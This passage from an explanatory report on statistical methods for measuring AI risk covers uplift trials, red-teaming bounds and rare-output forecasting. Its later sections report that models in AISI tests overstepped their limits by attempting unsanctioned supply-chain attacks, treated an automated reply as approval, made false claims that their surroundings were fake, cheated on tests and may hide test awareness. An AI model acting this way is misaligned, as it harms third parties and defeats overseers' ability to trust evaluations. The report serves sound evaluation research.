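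Within the model group, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. But the trial did not randomise how much participants used the models. Those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit, as the novices do in the hypothetical usage data.

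Because so few people finished the central tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a model to the results of all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They had not planned this analysis. They estimated that access makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three central tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The interval for the main result has the same upper limit of 2.62, but it was calculated differently and the match is a coincidence.

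Participants with models also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group got through each step except the last step of assembling DNA. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, although that conclusion relies on partial progress and an analysis chosen after the fact.

### What the null result excludes

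The interval around the main result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter of its value and with models multiplying it by 2.6, which would raise it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect an increase from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15. That ratio is inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out a relative effect of that size.

The trial ruled out the absolute increase of 21.6 percentage points that it was planned around. A standard calculation from the published counts puts the upper limit at about 7 points. Mid-2025 models did not enable another fifth of novices like these to finish, given eight weeks and a supplied laboratory. The trial doesn't show whether the ratio of success rates or the difference between them would carry over to people with a different success rate, so anyone applying the result to such people has to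 decide which to use.

The trial was less informative than planned because the tasks were harder than anyone expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters before the trial and reported the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters also expected higher success rates, with median predictions of 12% without models and 27% with them.

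The *power* of a trial is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Let p₁ be the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. To detect an increase from 5% to 10%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n = 7.84 × 55, or about 430 people per group. For 95% power, 1.64 replaces 0.84.

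| Success rate without and with the model | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 46 | 76 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 715 |
| 0.5% and 2.5% | 580 | 950 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 | 7,700 |

The Active Site trial had about 76 people per group, enough to detect a fivefold increase from 5% but far too few to reliably detect a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the odds of success had truly doubled, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting it.

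Researchers disagree about what power and significance level a trial should have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least 95% power at the 5% significance level, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims to reduce false alarms. A trial with 95% power at the 0.5% level would need about 1,090 people per group to detect an increase from 5% to 10%.

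The table also shows why trials are a poor way to measure rare successes directly. If one success rate is twice the other, reducing both tenfold makes the required trial about eleven times as large. Researchers can instead measure a more common outcome, such as completing an early step, but they have to assume that people who get further early on are more likely to finish. In the Active Site trial, the models' advantage at the earlier steps of assembling DNA had disappeared by the last step.

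### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The null result has two possible explanations. Laboratory work may depend on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If so, better models might not help novices much. Alternatively, the mid-2025 models may have given bad advice.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined this by going through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list, a purely computational problem. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt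 and another four used the wrong assembly method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of 12 in 56, or 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the older models did much worse with poorly written prompts. They expect a trial with newer models could show more uplift.

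The 41% is a conditional probability, P(success | right choices). At that rate, about 25 of the 60 people would have succeeded if models had given all of them the right advice. That estimate may be too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the others would have failed even with the right advice, and they describe 41% as an upper bound. Finding out would take another trial that randomly assigned who received correct advice.

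The evidence for uplift is much stronger on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

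*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, infers from the two studies that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is plausible, although 4.16 is a ratio of accuracy on questions and 0.79 is a ratio of people finishing a long project. A person who answers four times as many questions correctly may still fail in the laboratory. The physical project was also partly digital, as the wrong choices of DNA in the Active Site trial show.

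### From uplift to risk

Everyone in a trial attempts the task because the researchers ask them to, so the trial estimates the chance of success given an attempt. The chance of an attempt needs a separate estimate. Access to a model could also raise that chance, by making a project look feasible to people who would otherwise never have started. If access made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and tripled the number of attempts, successful attempts would become 4.2 times as common, but the trial would measure only the 1.4-fold increase.

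The volunteers also differ from the people who would make a real attempt. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that researchers can't recruit terrorists and so have to assume which of their characteristics matter. The Active Site trial could understate the danger because attackers could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, all of which the trial prohibited. It could also overstate the danger, since an attacker might be less able than a Boston undergraduate or have no training in using AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) adds that a group or institution may benefit from AI in ways that a study of individuals doesn't capture.

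Succeeding in the trial also takes much less than causing harm. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the separate tasks into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against inferring that these novices could complete one. If AI helped more with obtaining materials than with bench work, the trial would understate AI's total effect.

The *action* tested in the trial was giving people several leading models without safety classifiers, in addition to the internet. Releasing one model with working safeguards is a different action, and would probably provide less help with dangerous tasks. The estimate also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use, and the internet without AI is only one possible baseline.

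Finally, the result applies to the models of mid-2025. Participants received GPT-5 in the last weeks of the study and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, or as an estimate of what people could do using AI with better tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* supports this caution, because it explains that tools built around a model can raise its capability and enable help that the model's own restrictions would otherwise prevent.

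### Uplift as a standard measure

Despite these limits, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift should become a standard measure of AI safety. Most tests measure only whether a model can produce dangerous content, not whether someone could use the content or could have managed without it. Companies already make promises about uplift. OpenAI's policy, for example, is to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, which requires a comparison with people who don't have the model.

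Existing comparisons are hard to combine. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, four of which don't give a sample size. In 2024, RAND, a research institute, had 15 teams plan biological attacks, and teams with an AI model scored 0.94 times as high as those without. In OpenAI's study that year, which had 100 participants, accuracy on research tasks was 1.15 times as high with a model as without. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the models involved are now obsolete.

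Vaccaro and colleagues propose that each study compare people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The main measure would be the uplift ratio U, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. When a study finds no significant difference, they want researchers to test whether the effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. The interval for the Active Site trial's main result ends at 2.62, so the trial would have passed this test with a limit of U = 5 but failed with a limit of U = 2.

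However, a ratio works badly when success is rare. U is 5 both when success rises from 10% to 50% and when it rises from 0.01% to 0.05%, but the first increase creates a thousand times as many additional successes. If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model gives people a new capability. They have in mind people who truly could not succeed alone, but a small trial can easily have no successes in that group by chance. If the true success rate were 1% in both groups of a trial the size of Active Site's, there would be a 25% chance of seeing no successes without the model and at least one with it, so U would be infinite even though the model made no difference.

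The time and resources a trial needs are a serious obstacle. The Active Site trial scheduled almost 24,000 hours of participants' time. The same programme with 430 people per group would need about 134,000 hours, in addition to staff and laboratory space.

Researchers can't ethically run the most direct version of the experiment, so they use harmless substitute tasks and have to show that performance on these predicts performance on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring how similar two tasks are, then checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. This works for pairs of safe tasks, but checking a dangerous task would require measuring uplift on it, which the substitute is meant to avoid. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from the safe tasks to the dangerous one.

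The hardest objection to answer may be that trials are slow. Six months passed between the end of the Active Site trial and its publication, and developers release new models more often than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift quickly from its scores. Researchers could then reserve full trials for spot checks and worrying cases. This would need many comparable trials, and few exist. The models in the Active Site trial also did well on biology benchmarks without producing a significant improvement in the laboratory, so benchmark scores may be only weakly related to uplift in physical work.

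*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more modest remedies from interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies, including shared libraries of standard tasks, and testing systems that track model versions. These would make it easier to repeat a trial when a new model appears and to compare the results, but they would not shorten the eight weeks that participants spent in the laboratory.

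## Tests that create the trigger on purpose

Testing a model without volunteers is much faster than running a trial. In a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, testers give the model a harmful task, or a harmless task that requires similar skills. In *red-teaming*, they act as attackers and try to get harmful output from the model. In a *constructed scenario*, they put the model in an invented situation to see whether it misbehaves without being asked.

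In all of these tests, the tester supplies the trigger, so the result estimates P(H | do(T)). As in the trials, H is often only a stand-in for the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of checking whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.

### What natural triggers bring with them

When attackers choose their targets, P(H | T) can differ from P(H | do(T)). In a hypothetical example, attackers use a model to break into company networks. A security team watches 90% of the networks, and attacks on those succeed 1% of the time. Nobody watches the other 10%, where attacks succeed 30% of the time.

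| Who chooses the networks | Share of attacks on unwatched networks | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A tester, at random | 10% | 3.9% |
| Real attackers, looking for easy targets | 80% | 24.2% |
| A tester who uses only unwatched networks | 100% | 30% |

The 3.9% is P(H | do(T)) and the 24.2% is P(H | T). The 30% also comes from an intervention, but the tester both started the attack and removed the security team. If real attackers preferred rich, well-defended companies, P(H | T) could be lower than 3.9%.

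In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, instructed models to take control of part of a simulated company network it had built, called Zero Energy. The test did not include a security team. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

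Those conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no person or AI responded to the intrusion, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The 78% therefore applies to an attacker who is already partly inside the network and meets no response. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network, which would show how much the better start mattered.

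AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the models' results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards these results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. The test included neither defenders nor a human attacker, so it didn't measure their effects. An estimate for real attacks would have to account for both.

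### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose that a tester creates the trigger n times and sees no harm. Let q be the probability that harm follows from one trigger. If the trials are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials, the bound is 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the formula to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

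Each trial gives far more information about q, the probability of harm given the trigger, if the tester includes the trigger on purpose. Suppose one ordinary query in a million contains it. If a tester sends 300 ordinary queries, there is a 99.97% chance that none contains the trigger, so seeing no harm gives almost no information about q. If the tester puts the trigger in all 300 queries and still sees no harm, q is probably below 1%.

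Multiplying this bound by the trigger's frequency gives a limit on harm in ordinary use. The trigger's rarity alone limits harm to one query in a million, and the test lowers the limit to one in 100 million. Confirming the lower limit without the test would take about 300 million ordinary queries.

The multiplication assumes that P(H | T) is no higher than P(H | do(T)), meaning the model is no more likely to cause harm after a natural trigger than after the tester's. Suppose that one natural trigger in 20 takes a form the tester didn't think of, and that the model always causes harm in response. Then q is at least 5%, even if the tester runs 300,000 trials without seeing a failure. If the trigger's frequency is also a 95% upper bound, the product is only guaranteed to hold with 90% confidence, because either bound could be wrong.

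The bound also depends on whether the runs are independent. Testers often run each scenario several times. Suppose a model did nothing harmful in five runs of each of 100 scenarios. If all 500 runs were independent, the bound would be 0.6%. If the five runs of a scenario always turned out the same way, there would effectively be only 100 trials, and the bound would be 3%.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possible harm rates, one half the other, for a test with 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests). If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials wouldn't double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

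Testers can escape this limit by using a method that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that would succeed with probability 0.9 against a dangerous model and 0.1 against a safe one. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.85, even five failed campaigns would lower the odds by less than a factor of eight. An attack that works on almost every model therefore provides little evidence about whether any one of them is dangerous.

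### Declaring a capability absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats a developer's claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a hypothesis test. The tester chooses a threshold p₀ and initially assumes that the model's success rate is at least p₀. If the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be sufficiently improbable under that assumption, the tester concludes that the true rate is below p₀.

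For a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model, the tester needs 299 trials without a success. If there is one success, the tester needs 473 trials in total, and if there are two, 628. A test with the minimum number of trials will often fail to clear a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. For example, a model with a true rate of 0.5% would have no successes in 299 trials only 22% of the time.

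Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a *sequential* test, which can stop early. After each trial, the tester calculates how probable the results so far would be at the threshold and at a lower rate chosen in advance. The test ends when the ratio of these probabilities rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. When the capability is absent, the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than the ordinary test for the same guarantees. Repeating the ordinary test after every trial would not be valid, because each repetition adds another chance of a false all-clear.

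Testing for several capabilities also raises the chance of at least one false all-clear. To keep that chance at 5% across ten capabilities, a tester can allow a 0.5% risk for each, which raises the requirement from 299 clean trials to 528 for each capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too little statistical power to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

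More trials won't help if the testers use the model badly. The success rate in the hypothesis test depends on the prompts, tools and computing budgets used, and an attacker may have better ones. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities. Yet Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment.

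The two positions are compatible if the upper bound rests partly on the test and partly on a separate argument that nobody in that deployment will get more out of the model than the testers did. AISI asks for such an argument in its template for showing that a system is incapable of harm. Developers have to explain why their tests were sufficient, for example by giving evidence that the model didn't deliberately underperform and that the testers tried hard enough. AISI says confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

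In the theoretical model by Bova and colleagues, the most severe test that a model passes sets the estimate of its danger. If the tests have the same sensitivity r at every level of danger, the probability of missing a model that is a distance x above a threshold is exp(−rx). The probability of detection reaches 95% at x = 3/r, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound. A developer that wants a 95% chance of catching models at some level of danger should therefore set its alarm 3/r below that level as a safety margin.

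Adding tests of easy tasks wouldn't reduce this margin, because it depends only on sensitivity between the alarm and the model's true level. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the estimated frontier and more severe tests.

Their model assumes that an AI system always fails tests above its true level, but a system that cheats can pass them. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, and warned that a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has actually exploited a flaw in the test. Because the estimate depends on the most severe test passed, a single false pass can make it too high.

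### An attack that nobody requested

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, examines what models do unasked, whereas capability tests measure what a model can do when asked. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its target by tampering with software the target uses. In the simulations, models had a legitimate cybersecurity exercise to solve, but could also attack outside software projects unrelated to it.

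GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Souly and colleagues counted attempts whether or not the simulated project owner accepted the code, so the percentages are not rates of successful attack.

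The percentages are conditional on all of the following:

- The model was working on a difficult cybersecurity exercise with a specified target.
- Its earlier attempts had failed, according to a summary that AISI had written in advance for most scenarios.
- Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident.
- AISI had switched off the *cyber classifiers*, the separate safeguards that OpenAI uses to block such activity.
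- No human answered the model's questions.
- Another AI model simulated the results of every action, and each run had a limit of 200 turns.

AISI also used a model to write 100 scenarios, with guidance on what was likely to elicit the behaviour, so they were far from a random sample of cybersecurity work. The 29.2% is an average over these scenarios, and doesn't measure the share of Astra's users who would see an attack or the share of real exercises that would lead to one. Souly and colleagues think the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. But some runs reached the turn limit while the model was still working towards an attack, so longer runs might have produced a higher rate.

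AISI took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing and changed the trigger slightly by adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope". Attempted attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Because the scenarios were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the instruction made a difference in the simulation, though the rates may not hold outside it.

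In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. The rate of attacks might be much lower if a person were available to say no. But many companies run agents without supervision, and the automated reply may be realistic for them.

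AISI later tested more models on 100 such scenarios, again with classifiers off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates below and the main reason that appeared in each model's reasoning when it did not complete an attack. The Mythos and Opus models come from Anthropic.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not completing one |
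|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Both models scored zero. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack if the same scenarios made an attack easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the rules or the harm, which is more reassuring if it would reason the same way outside a test.

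### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes detect that a situation is artificial, which can bias the measured rate in either direction. The rate may be too high if a model attacks because it infers that its targets are simulated and no one will get hurt, or too low if it refrains from attacking because it infers that it is being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both beliefs in the models' written reasoning. In 89% of its runs, Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models. Part of Astra's higher attack rate may therefore come from recognising the simulation. Comparing runs with and without such statements wouldn't show whether it does, because a longer run gives a model more opportunities to notice flaws and to attack.

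Stated beliefs may also be excuses. Souly and colleagues found that Astra sometimes cited nonexistent errors as evidence that its surroundings were fake. In one case, it claimed a 64-character string had only 63. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

Changing a belief is a more direct way to test whether it matters. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with Mythos 5 by reconstructing a July 2026 incident in which the model had attempted an attack on real people during an AISI test. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added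 a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Belief in a simulation therefore seems a poor explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour, although these runs were also simulated. AISI left Astra out because Astra recognised the simulation too often.

The opposite error is harder to rule out. The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better training. A model's reasoning also doesn't reveal every suspicion. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified it as a test of its behaviour 45% of the time.

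Recognition also weakens the 3/n bound. Suppose a model behaves well in 300 trials but recognises 270 of them as tests. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the bound on its rate of bad behaviour in that condition is 10%, not 1%. If it recognises every trial, there is no bound. Models suspect a test less often in real traffic than in constructed tests, so a model's behaviour in testing may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

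### The objection to contrived scenarios

Critics can argue that rates from such tests are uninformative, because the tester can change them by rewriting the scenario and the model may detect that it is being tested. The effect of AISI's extra sentence supports this argument, as do OpenAI's own tests, which rank the models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

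These results don't contradict AISI's, since Astra could behave better than Sol in most situations and worse in the ones AISI built. But they mean that even the claim "Astra is more likely than Sol to exceed its instructions" must specify the situation.

The usual reply is that such tests are meant to show what is possible, not how often it happens. A single attempted attack refutes the claim that a model would never attempt one in such a situation. Kaur makes a similar point about capabilities, arguing that a harmful output that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model can produce it, however rare it is in use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models say this in real deployments too. Souly and colleagues add that Astra broke its instructions whether or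 not the targets were real.

This reply is convincing for tests that find harmful behaviour, but not for tests that find none, since finding no attack in 100 contrived scenarios doesn't show that an attack is impossible in others. Even when a test shows that an attack is possible, a developer deciding how much to spend on preventing it also needs to know how often agents meet situations like AISI's, and how often they would attack with the safeguards on. Multiplying 29.2% by a guess at how often difficult cybersecurity exercises occur would not estimate either frequency, because most such exercises lack the other conditions that AISI imposed.

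## Estimating rare outputs from samples

A developer can run a few thousand test queries before releasing a model, and users may then send billions a day. If none of 1,000 test queries leads to harm, the 3/n bound puts the rate of harm below 0.3%, which still allows three million harmful answers per billion queries. Researchers have found ways to estimate rarer harms from the same number of queries. Some measure how likely each query was to cause harm and extrapolate from the most dangerous ones. Others deliberately make the rare behaviour more common, then correct the estimate to account for the change.

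### The elicitation probability

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and harmful instructions the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behaviour. A test that samples a single answer will usually miss the behaviour whether this probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion, although a query with the higher probability is far more dangerous.

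Let p₁ to pₙ be the elicitation probabilities of n queries. Jones and colleagues derive three measures of risk from them:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest of these probabilities.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one harmful answer if users send each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n when all the queries are equally dangerous.

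Two hypothetical sets of 100,000 queries show how far the measures can diverge.

| Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency (threshold 0.5) | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 for every query | 0.00001 | 0 | 63% |
| 0.9 for one query, 0 for the rest | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 90% |

Blocking one query would remove all the risk in the second set and almost none in the first. In experiments, Jones and colleagues also found high aggregate risk where no single query was likely to cause harm.

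### Extrapolating to the most dangerous query

Worst-query risk tends to rise with the number of queries, because a larger set is more likely to include an extreme one. To forecast it for 100,000 queries, a developer needs to find the threshold of elicitation probability that only one query in 100,000 exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries probably contains no query above that threshold, so the developer has to extrapolate.

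Jones and colleagues do this with what they call the *Gumbel-tail method*:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and can take any value, so every forecast score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
2. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Assume that for high scores its logarithm follows a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
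3. Let ψₙ be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(ψₙ) = 1/n, so −log n = aψₙ + b.
4. Rearranging gives ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, which is a straight line when plotted against log n.
5. Convert the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

The assumption in step 2 comes from *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel type, log S is approximately a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues assume, without proof, that elicitation scores are of this type. They support the assumption with an analogy to the way a model's prediction error falls during training, and then check whether the forecasts work.

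Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Because ψ is linear in log n, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Here −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p for the top query | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.0022 |
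| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 0.017 |

The forecast for 100,000 queries is therefore about 1.7%, although no query in the test had a probability near that. The forecast is sensitive to small errors. It would be 3.9% if the top query in 1,000 had a probability of 2 in 10,000, and 0.6% if that probability were 0.5 in 10,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores, and they acknowledge that chance differences between test sets can still affect the result.

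### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the risk from 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their base versions. Anthropic released these in 2024 and has replaced them several times, so the results are evidence about the forecasting method, not current models.

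For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, a method they call log-normal. The errors below were averaged on a logarithmic scale and then converted into factors.

| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Error in worst-query risk | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error in behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
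| Error in aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

The Gumbel-tail method was better on every measure, and its errors were more often overestimates of the risk. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. For the average error to be as large as a factor of 50, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of well over 1,000 on average. A developer with only one test set can't tell whether its forecast is within a factor of ten or much further off.

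Jones and colleagues based these results on the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate in a single pass through the model. Estimating an elicitation probability of one in a million by sampling would have taken millions of answers per query. But the calculation doesn't count other ways of giving the same information.

They checked the shortcut on a smaller scale by sampling 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searching them for a telltale keyword. Worst-query forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of only 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that no later query would be worse than the worst test query. This was an easier task, because many of the probabilities were already high and had little room to grow. When no test query had reached 50% but a later one did, the method predicted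 it 75% of the time.

Forecasts of behaviour without an attacker were also accurate. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.15 on average. The researchers point out that the model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in a real task.

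None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, because that is only slightly further along a logarithmic plot. They have no data at that scale, and in one experiment the method's tendency to overestimate grew as it forecast further.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* avoids extrapolation by sampling from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, and then giving each result a weight that cancels the change. If p(x) is the original probability of a result x and q(x) is its probability in the new distribution, then

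P(harm) = the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over samples drawn from q

where h(x) is 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gives one harmful answer to a query once in 10,000 times, and an altered copy gives the same answer half the time. If we sample 500 answers from the original, there is a 95% chance that none are harmful. The same number from the copy would include about 250 harmful answers. The copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give the harmful answer, so we count each one as 1/5,000 of an answer. The 250 answers then add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct probability for the original.

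Red-teaming, like importance sampling, makes harmful outputs more common, but the testers don't know by how much, so they can't convert their success rate into a frequency in ordinary use. Importance sampling allows that conversion because each sample's probability is known both in ordinary use and under the sampling method.

Like the reweighting of selected cases in courts and banks, the method requires overlap. The new distribution must give every harmful result some chance of appearing, and in practice a very small chance is not enough. Suppose the original model also gives a second harmful answer 3 times in 10,000, but the altered copy gives it only once in 10,000. The true probability of harm is now 0.0004. A sample of 500 has a 95% chance of missing the second answer, in which case the estimate will be about 0.0001. If the answer appears once, it has a weight of 3 and the estimate rises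 to about 0.006, which is 15 times too high. The estimates are correct on average over many samples, but any single estimate is likely to be wrong.

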